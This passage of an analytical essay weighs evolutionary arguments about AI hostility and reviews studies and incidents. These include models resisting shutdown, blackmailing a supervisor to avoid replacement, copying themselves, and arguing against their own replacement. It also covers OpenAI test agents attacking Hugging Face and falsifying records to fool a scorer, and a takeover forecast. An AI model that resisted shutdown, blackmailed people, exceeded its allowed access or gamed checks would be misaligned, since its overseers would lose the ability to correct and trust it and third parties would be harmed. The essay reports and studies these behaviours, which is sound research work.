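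Boudry's proposal for conditional goals is more promising, and researchers have tried to build agents with something similar. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a game. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that made the game last longer. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button because the extra time lets them collect more coins. The specially trained agents collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had, but chose more or less at random whether to extend the game.

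Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown for the sake of future coins, but also no reason to keep itself running when that would be useful. Thorstad shows that it may therefore forgo any number of coins. A robot watching over a patient at night would be less useful if it did not care whether its battery lasted until morning.

Another difficulty is that developers train today's leading AI systems rather than writing goals into them directly, so a system may learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but not elsewhere. In a 2023 model of this problem, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to perfect behaviour in training. They described new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown, because there are many ways to keep running and only one way to shut down.

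Thorstad finds their assumption implausible. A person who has learned not to steal does not have to work out from scratch whether to steal an unattended albino snake, and AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. He is probably right that the possible goals are not all equally likely. But a system that usually applies its training sensibly may still not have learned the rule Boudry wants, so developers have to test whether it has.

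Language models also learn from human writing. They did not go through natural selection, but the people who wrote the text did, and those people described lying, revenge and the fear of death. A system could therefore act as if it had a survival drive without having one. Boudry accepts that a model can imitate human deception. He does not think this reveals a stable disposition, but he considers it reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

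### Could competition select selfish AI?

LeCun and Zador's argument is about where AI came from, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will affect AI from now on, whether or not anyone intends it. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified, none of which requires genes or living things. Individuals must differ, they must pass on some of their characteristics, and some variants must spread more than others because of those characteristics.

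Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. He also expects competition to make companies delegate more decisions to AI, with less oversight. One company might tell its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and other companies will copy them.

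Even a small advantage compounds over generations. If 1% of AI agents cut corners in this way and spread 10% faster than the others in each generation, about half of all agents would cut corners after 48 generations. Forty-eight human generations would take more than a thousand years, but AI generations could be very short.

However, Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Such an AI needs no survival drive or hostility. Selection for this kind of selfishness would give people more reason to fear being displaced by AI than being attacked by it. But Hendrycks also expects many successful agents to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves.

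Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders selected against aggression in dogs, partly by killing those that attacked people. The Quillette essay made a similar comparison, and *The Selfish Machine* adds that the comparison holds only if people control reproduction. At present they do, because they decide which AI systems to develop and release.

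Domestication works only if people can detect the trait they want to remove often enough. If testers find and remove 20% of the corner-cutting agents in every generation, these agents decline by 12% per generation relative to the others (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88) and eventually almost disappear. If testers find and remove only 5%, the agents keep spreading (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045).

Selfishness in an AI may be hard to detect, because an AI that understood how people were selecting it could behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But if testers overlook a bad habit, systems with that habit will survive whether or not they are trying to hide it. Breeders who did not understand genetics sometimes produced poisonous crops by accident. Boudry and Friederich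 argue that such ignorance does not favour selfishness in particular, which seems right, though it could if selfish systems also scored better on whatever developers measured.

Domestication does not guarantee safety either. People have bred some dogs to be aggressive, and armed forces could select AI systems for being lethal. Breeding also doesn't remove every wild trait. In a plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that cattle, sheep and pigs still resist being slaughtered after thousands of years of domestication. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so it may be easier to keep them from resisting, although they may learn some resistance from human writing.

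Boudry and Friederich do not think that competition between companies has to make AI dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Nuclear power has also become safer. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. Another difference is that a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas the buyer of an AI system may profit from behaviour that harms someone else. Such a buyer might prefer agents that break the law without getting caught.

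They also concede that Hendrycks would have a point if people lost control of how AI systems reproduce. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, and competed for computing time and money, would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. If the copies also varied, blind selection could favour those that resisted being switched off. Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI should probably be illegal for this reason. Very intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, in which case selection would not be blind, but people would not control it either. Whether the fifth premise stays true therefore depends partly on what people allow AI systems to do.

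### Competition for resources

An AI without a survival drive could still be dangerous if it competed with people for resources, as neighbouring chimpanzee communities compete for land. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, which criticises such predictions, quotes the claim that AI would kill people because they "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", not out of hatred.

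In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people provide the energy, chips and networks that AI systems need to maintain themselves. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. The essay therefore concludes that a mutually beneficial relationship is far more likely than competition.

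Richards and his co-authors also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction. Many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. This is a good reason not to treat intelligence as the cause of extinctions, but it is little reason to worry less about AI. If plants did cause the extinction, they did so without hostility or a drive to dominate, and people who worry about an indifferent AI fear something similar.

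The argument from dependence also applies only while AI needs people, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. If machines ran the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping without human help, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were a drain on resources. They expect such an economy to be a long way off, and each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene. But a company that automates a chip factory to save money may not see this as a moment to reconsider. Pinker also thinks an AI would need human cooperation, without which it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". But an AI could obtain that cooperation by paying or deceiving people.

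An AI that depended on people might still treat them badly. Farmers depend on their cattle but decide how the cattle live and when they die. An AI that needed engineers to repair its data centres would have a reason to keep enough engineers alive, but not to obey them or look after everyone else.

Most chimpanzee attacks came when the attackers greatly outnumbered their victims, so competition for resources was not enough to make them attack. Attacking people would be a serious risk for AI as long as it depends on them and they can switch it off. That deterrent would weaken if AI became more powerful and could manage without people.

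Whether AI would compete with people depends on its goals. An AI whose only task is to book a flight has no use for most of the world's resources. An AI would be more likely to compete with people if more resources would always help it achieve its goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Even AIs with modest goals could compete with people if there were many copies of them, because each copy would need chips and electricity.

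Data centres already use land and electricity that people could use for other things. For now, this is a conflict between people, because companies decide where to build data centres and how much power to buy. Someone whose electricity bill rises because of a new data centre can complain to the company or to the officials who approved it. That person would be competing with AI only if AI systems made those decisions and nobody could overrule them.

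## What tests and incidents show about self-preservation in AI

Whether an AI system resists being switched off should depend on its goals. A model with a survival drive should resist in many situations, whether or not it has work to finish. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models did resist, in a few cases nearly every time, but small changes to the instructions often stopped the resistance. This is hard to reconcile with a drive that holds across situations, but it also means that whether these models could be switched off depended on their instructions.

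A model without a self-preservation drive might resist shutdown for three main reasons. It may be protecting its task, which would be instrumental convergence on a small scale. In that case, it should stop resisting once someone cancels the task. It may be imitating how people, or AIs in stories, react to threats, in which case it should respond to names, characters and drama. Or it may be confused because it has been told both to finish and to stop, but not which instruction takes priority. It should then comply once the instructions are clear.

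### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model saw a message that running the command again would start a script to switch the model off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

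Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its work, and to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

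The results for GPT-5 and o3 fit well with the idea that the models were confused. They also fit with the idea that the models were protecting their task, because an instruction to allow shutdown changes what counts as doing the task properly, much as a penalty for resisting would. Grok 4's results are harder to explain by confusion, at least after the researchers had said that shutdown mattered more than the task.

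Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 that even the remaining resistance went away with clearer wording. When they explained to three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem, none of them resisted. The models also stopped resisting when told that the researchers were going to wipe them and install a more capable system. Of all the results from this test, this one is the hardest to reconcile with a survival drive, because an animal that wanted to live would presumably fight harder if it knew it was about to be killed and replaced.

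Thorstad also points out that the models could not do any significant harm in the test, that it covered a single kind of task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He is right that the test is weak evidence for predictions about catastrophes. But it does bear on the more ordinary question of whether an operator can count on a model to stop. Someone who needs to stop a system in a hurry may not word the request as carefully as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did.

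### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published a more alarming test, a study of "agentic misalignment". Its model Claude could read the emails of an invented company, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation.

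Blackmail is closer to what people fear than a skipped shutdown script, because the model threatened a particular person. Whether it was hostile depends on whether the model had any motive behind the threat. Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress that it had none. He thinks every detail of the set-up pointed to blackmail. The emails presented the shutdown as the permanent erasure of everything in the system, and sympathetic colleagues lamented it as if a friend were about to be executed. A model that has learned to continue stories will continue this one with blackmail. Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

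Amanda Gefter makes a related criticism in Quanta Magazine. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter looked up the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the experiment. The researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. In a made-up email, the company then explained that it no longer shared that goal and was therefore replacing the model. The email also described how the model could copy itself. Gefter thinks the chatbot did not care about being shut down until a human told it to care.

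This is a good objection to Hinton's remark that such systems "want to survive like we do", but a weaker one to the instrumental argument. The researchers told the model to promote renewable energy, not to survive, and the model connected that goal to its own survival. The email made the connection very easy, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would find it unaided. But the instrumental argument has always been about systems that someone has given a goal, and people do give AI agents goals.

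The experimenters have since accepted much of the role-play criticism. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of Anthropic's later work, concludes that Claude took the prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. In one test, the AI in the scenario could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when that AI had another name than when it was called Claude. The name does not affect whether the AI survives or finishes its task, so this result clearly favours imitation as the explanation. However, the rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude.

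Kutasov and colleagues treat the blackmail as a symptom of a wider gap in Claude's safety training. At the time, almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, and very little of it covered situations in which Claude could use tools and act. They do not conclude that the behaviour was harmless. Even Boudry and Melanie Mitchell, who doubt that models want to survive, accept that role-play can be dangerous.

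The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real and not a test. This also counts against the idea that they misbehaved only because they recognized the fiction and played along, since they would then have behaved worse when they suspected a test. It isn't conclusive, because a model that writes "this is real" may just be more absorbed in its role. But it suggests that models behave better than usual when they suspect a test, in which case tests would understate the problem.

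### Arguing for one's own side

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to measure self-preservation without asking models about it, because developers train models to deny such motives. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company has to decide whether to replace its current AI with a new one that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its possible replacement.

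A consistent model would give the same answer in both roles, whether or not it thought the improvement justified switching. The researchers counted how often a model rejected the switch as the current system but recommended it as the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 3.5% of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 61.3% and a fast version of Grok 4 in 77.7%. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Random answers would have produced just as many reversals in the other direction, with a model recommending the switch as the current system and rejecting it as the replacement, but those were extremely rare.

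Models often justified the reversal with made-up reasons. A model would warn about risks and costs of switching that the scenario did not mention when it was the current system, but dismiss the same costs when it was the replacement. This happened most when the new system was less than two points better, so that either decision was defensible.

"Self-preservation" is probably the wrong name for this. The model was neither of the two systems, and it argued for whichever one the researchers had assigned to it. In one of the two roles it had nothing to preserve, because the replacement was not yet in use. The imitation explanation predicts that a model will favor its assigned role. Extra reasoning also reduced the bias. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, reversed itself in 69.8% of scenarios when it reasoned briefly and in 37.9% when it reasoned at length. If the bias came from models working out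 that they must survive to achieve their goals, more reasoning should not have reduced it so much.

But models were less biased when the scenario described the new system as a continuation of the old one, and more biased when it described the two as competitors. They still favoured themselves when the scenario explicitly said that keeping the current system was a security risk. Whatever the cause of the bias, a company that asks an AI whether to replace it should therefore get a second opinion.

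*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes research in which some models also acted to keep another model running. A drive to preserve oneself cannot directly explain that behavior. In the paper's own experiment, a small model was given a choice between "keep" and "stop". Choosing "keep" does not show that the model has a motive or an intention to survive, according to the paper.

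### Requests to stop in the middle of ordinary work

The newest large study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), uses no dramatic scenarios. It took records of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks and inserted a request to stop. The model under test read the record up to that point and responded as if the work were its own. The study tested seven models with six kinds of request, each inserted at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could also check a digital signature that showed whether a request came from their operator.

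With that check available, models failed to comply, by refusing, postponing or carrying on, in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real software developers. The researchers also ran a smaller version without a way to check, and hid unauthorised stop requests, which the agents were supposed to ignore, in files that the agents read. The table gives the results for the terminal tasks.

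| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden, unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

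Fable 5's 23.0% is misleading on its own. The model always stopped when it could check who was asking, and it ignored nearly all of the unauthorised requests, so it was probably suspicious of messages from unknown senders rather than trying to preserve itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more obedient, but it would also stop for almost anyone. Much of what looks like resistance in these trials seems to be uncertainty about authority, which fits the confusion explanation.

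Confusion does not explain all the failures. In the sessions with real developers, 60.8% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first (25.8% of failures), followed by suspicion of the request (20.7%). Kimi confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished its repair to the software but not yet submitted it. Another time, it was ordered to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and it treated this as a reason to hurry. On the programming tasks, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% late in the work, and models also claimed more often that the job was almost done.

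These are reasons for protecting a task, and a plumber interrupted with one joint left to tighten might give the same ones. None of the main categories of stated reasons was a wish to keep existing, although 8% to 17% of failures, depending on the tasks, fell into a mixed "other" category. Models also complied most readily when the message said that someone had cancelled the task. This is what we would expect if the models were protecting the task, but the comparison is imperfect because the cancellation message was the only one of the six that did not order the agent to stop.

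The reasons the agents gave may not be the real ones. Another AI model sorted the explanations into categories, and on the programming tasks about half of the failures came with no explanation. Still, Biyani and colleagues asked ordinary agents to stop ordinary work tens of thousands of times, and found much less resistance than the earlier tests had. This difference supports Boudry's claim that staging matters. Some of it may also come from newer models and better training, since the studies tested different systems.

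### What models learn from stories

If models imitate the text they learn from, their behavior depends partly on its content. Before developers train them to behave as assistants, models learn from human writing that includes science fiction about murderous computers and many articles that predict disaster. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This would make the fear of hostile AI partly self-fulfilling, because people who wrote about it would have taught models the behavior they feared.

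Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment on this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch on the same kind of general web text and varied only the material about AI. They left the text unchanged for the first model. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they kept the unfiltered text and added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

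The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would be useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written the artificial documents to match some of these questions and kept the other questions for a separate check.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choice, questions that matched the documents | Harmful choice, other questions |
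|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, even on questions that no document had covered, while bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to such questions. A model that picked at random between the two options would also make the harmful choice 50% of the time, so the model trained on bad examples may have had no particular tendency towards harm. After further training as an assistant, it made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, although bad examples they added near the end of the first stage of training did have a lasting effect.

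The filtered model provides the most direct evidence of how real human writing about AI affects models. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, so something in what people write about AI apparently makes models behave worse. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as frightening stories, so the experiment can't show that the frightening stories caused the effect. The models were also small, answered multiple-choice questions, and were trained only once per version, so the results are weak evidence of how a capable agent with access to a company's email would behave.

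Anthropic's own experiments used more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model further on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character, and on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training Claude on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

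This shows that good stories help, but not that evil ones caused the blackmail, since good stories could reduce it even if it had another cause. Anthropic's explanation of where the blackmail came from is plausible and fits the experiment with names, but it is still an inference from what reduced the behaviour.

Stories with only human characters can also change how an AI behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser quietly starts giving harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained on only the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with insults. In further experiments, the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled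 it, such as helpful ones.

Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing hostility in the strict sense, because the model harmed the person who had insulted it. It did so without an evolved temper, because researchers had given it examples of human spite, which made up fewer than one in fifty of the stories. If ordinary text, which is far more plentiful and messier, has the same effect, deleting every story about evil robots would not remove the problem, because people have also written a great deal about taking revenge on each other.

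Developers could also teach self-preservation directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on short answers that defended their continued operation, for example by mentioning working relationships and unfinished tasks that would be lost in a shutdown. When given 36 longer scenarios about shutdown and replacement, the models argued for their own survival in those too. Nobody would do this to a commercial product on purpose, but the result shows that a model can acquire something that looks like a survival drive without an evolutionary history. This weakens the fifth premise as a claim about what AI systems must be like.

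### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far caused real damage outside a test, and self-preservation seems to have had little to do with it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into software. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

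OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers and disqualify them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

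The agents attacked another company to get around that check, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put it in place. The agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

Nothing in this account requires hostility. The agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face and attacked it as a possible source of clues, but an attack can do harm without hostility. Many of them recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. At least one stayed out, and the *Brief independent investigation* quotes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious. So the agents had the information they needed to see that the attack was wrong, and most of them gave it too little weight.

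How the agents treated their own runs is even harder to explain by a survival drive. Progress often depended on an agent trying something that might ruin its own chances, and Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that several agents that volunteered for these experiments ended their runs early. Agents strongly disposed to preserve themselves would have left the risks to others.

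That willingness is also hard to explain as task protection, since an agent that cares only about its own task should not sacrifice it. The agents may have been willing partly because they had little to lose, since many had impossible tasks and some believed they had already seen too much to pass honestly. But Cotra also saw agents help others when it did nothing for their own task, and press one another to accept sacrifices in what she calls a very human way. They may have been imitating how people behave in a team, but nobody has tested this.

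The evidence about motives has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data was missing some of the communication, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The agents under investigation had also been trying to falsify their own records, and they succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small trials. A hidden motive is therefore possible, but the investigators found no evidence of one.

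The absence of malice did not reassure Cotra, who wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, and that they might use it to gradually take control of the company. This personal forecast depends on further jumps in ability and ambition, which may not come. In her scenario agents would have to protect themselves from discovery, but they could do so to achieve whatever goal they already had, which in July was a passing score.

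## Whether explaining a fear discredits it

The conclusion of the evolutionary argument is that the expectation of hostility from AI is unfounded. "Unfounded" could mean that the expectation is false, or only that people have no good reason for it. Someone who predicts rain because of her horoscope has no good reason for her prediction, but it may still rain. An explanation of why people fear AI could at most show that they lack a good reason, and showing that evolution contributed to the fear is not enough to establish even that.

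### The genetic fallacy

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man. She may be right about why he said it, but his reason for saying it doesn't affect whether it is true. She commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true.

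*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease led to his views on alienation. Even if it did, a critic would still have to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave for those views.

The 2017 essay in Quillette does not commit the fallacy in this simple form. It attributes the fear of AI to an evolved bias, but it also argues separately that AI will not be aggressive. The separate argument is the one that matters, because evolutionary history can explain why people wrongly expect hostility only after someone has shown that they are wrong.

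### When a cause does undermine a belief

The origin of a belief is not always irrelevant. If a man decides whether his new neighbour is a thief by flipping a coin, he should drop the belief once someone reminds him how he formed it. The coin would have landed the same way whether or not the neighbour stole things, so it does not track the truth. An argument that discredits a belief in this way is a debunking argument, and Kahane sets out its structure:

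1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

A bias can be predictable and still fail to track the truth. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. We can predict her admiration, but we can't use it to judge how he behaves.

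An irrelevant cause discredits a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for evidence, since every belief has some irrelevant causes. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity. Similarly, a woman who became interested in AI after seeing a frightening film and then spent two years reading test results may have based her present opinion on those results.

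*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) makes the best-known argument of this kind, against philosophers who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. People almost everywhere value their own survival and feel obliged to help their children, and Street attributes much of this to natural selection. If selection had nothing to do with what is really good, trusting the values it produced is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Street's opponents can answer that selection favoured ancestors who recognised what was really good. She thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is really good.

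Street's argument does not easily apply to beliefs about danger. Selection favoured a fear of lions because lions kill people, so the fear tracked a real danger. Kahane therefore limits his claim to values, and assumes that evolution made human perception a fairly reliable guide to ordinary facts. Whether an AI system will harm someone is a question of fact, so people's evolved wariness is not automatically a worthless guide to it.

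A critic of AI fear therefore has to argue that there is an evolutionary mismatch, meaning that wariness which helped people detect danger from predators and strangers does not help them detect it from machines. This may be true of a fear of eerie voices or metal faces, but it is less plausible for a fear of power or independence, because those traits would affect how dangerous any agent is.

Kahane points out that a debunker does not have to prove any particular evolutionary story, as long as some process unaffected by whether the belief is true probably explains it. It would not matter, for instance, whether predators or rival groups had done more to make people wary. But the debunker does have to show that people have a strong inborn disposition towards the belief, and Americans' worries about AI have changed along party lines within a few years, which suggests that much of the fear is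 learned.

People can also correct their beliefs about AI more easily than their values. Street considers the objection that people could correct their values through reflection, but replies that they can test their values only against other values, which natural selection has also influenced. By contrast, someone who fears that an AI system will resist being switched off can test that belief by trying to switch it off.

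According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, a defence of Street, the philosopher Katia Vavova objects that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. Anyone who dismisses fear of AI merely because it has an evolutionary origin faces a similar problem. Evolution also produced the eyes and brains they use to examine AI systems, so a test that discredits everything evolution produced would discredit their conclusions too.

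### How much evidence a fear provides

Suppose a person's sense of danger is so sensitive that she fears 95% of the dangerous systems she meets and 90% of the safe ones. Before meeting a new system, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. In 1,000 such meetings, she would fear 95 of the 100 dangerous systems and 810 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 905 systems she fears, 95 are dangerous, which is about 10.5%, so feeling afraid of a new system raises her estimate by about half a percentage point.

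The table compares her with people whose fear is more or less discriminating than hers. Everyone starts with an estimate of 10%, and all the figures are invented for illustration.

| Fears this share of dangerous systems | Fears this share of safe systems | Estimate after feeling afraid | Estimate after feeling no fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

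A debunking argument can have a large effect on someone who has overrated her own instincts. If she believed that her fear was as discriminating as in the top row, feeling afraid would have raised her estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 35%. On learning that she reacts to nearly everything, she should lower her estimate to about 10.5%. She should not go below 10%, because learning that her fear is unreliable gives her no reason to think the danger is absent.

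Fear would be evidence of safety only if people feared safe systems more often than dangerous ones. That could happen if dangerous systems were unusually charming, for example, but this is not part of the evolutionary argument. According to that argument, people feel afraid whether or not a system is dangerous, as in the bottom row, so their fear is no evidence either way. The 10% estimate has to be based on something else, such as tests of AI systems or arguments about how they will behave.

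The figures in the middle row also show that an oversensitive person's calm is more informative than her fear. When someone who fears nearly everything feels no fear, her estimate should fall by almost half.

Asking many people provides better evidence if their reactions are independent. If 40 people each had the sensitivity in the middle row and reacted to a system independently, their unanimous fear would raise an estimate of 10% to about 49%. But according to the evolutionary argument, people inherited the same disposition, so their reactions would not be independent. In the extreme case, where whatever frightens one of them frightens all of them, 40 frightened people provide no more evidence than one. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's similar point that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it does not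 help to justify it. To the extent that the evolutionary explanation is right, then, a poll in which most people say they fear AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Robin Hanson's charge

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, has made the most direct attempt to discredit fear of AI by explaining it. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), he accuses people of "othering" AI, which he defines as uniting against a group and refusing to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with its members as people do among themselves. He attributes the habit partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change, which ignorance makes worse.

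In his blog post *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson attributes the habit to two tendencies. People are warier of things the less familiar those things are, and they side with those who are like them against those who are not. He accepts that this is often sensible, because people find it harder to predict what they don't understand. But he thinks it goes wrong when they hear that AI may become very capable and very different from them, perhaps quickly. Once they are frightened enough, he says, any chance of danger feels too high, so they stop caring how unlikely it is or how much warning they would get.

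Hanson bases this diagnosis partly on a dozen recorded conversations of roughly an hour each. They may have taught him how worried people talk, but they can't show that an inherited fear of difference caused the worry. Someone who had concluded on good evidence that AI could kill everyone would also consider even a small chance of that too high.

Hanson also argues that the fear runs against what natural selection favours. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that codes for a person's behaviour and gets passed on, and says that for at least 10,000 years most of this has been culture rather than DNA. People are giving AI systems their humour, love, law and markets, so in his view AI systems will carry human genes in this broad sense. Selection favours creatures that help their descendants, including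 descendants very different from themselves. Hanson thinks people lack an instinct to help distant or artificial descendants only because their ancestors never had the chance to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren.

Hanson compares worrying about AI to keeping everyone on Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber those who stayed, and perhaps kill them. Once there are two populations, each may have reason to promote its own side. Before anyone has left, he says, there are no sides, only different descendants people could have.

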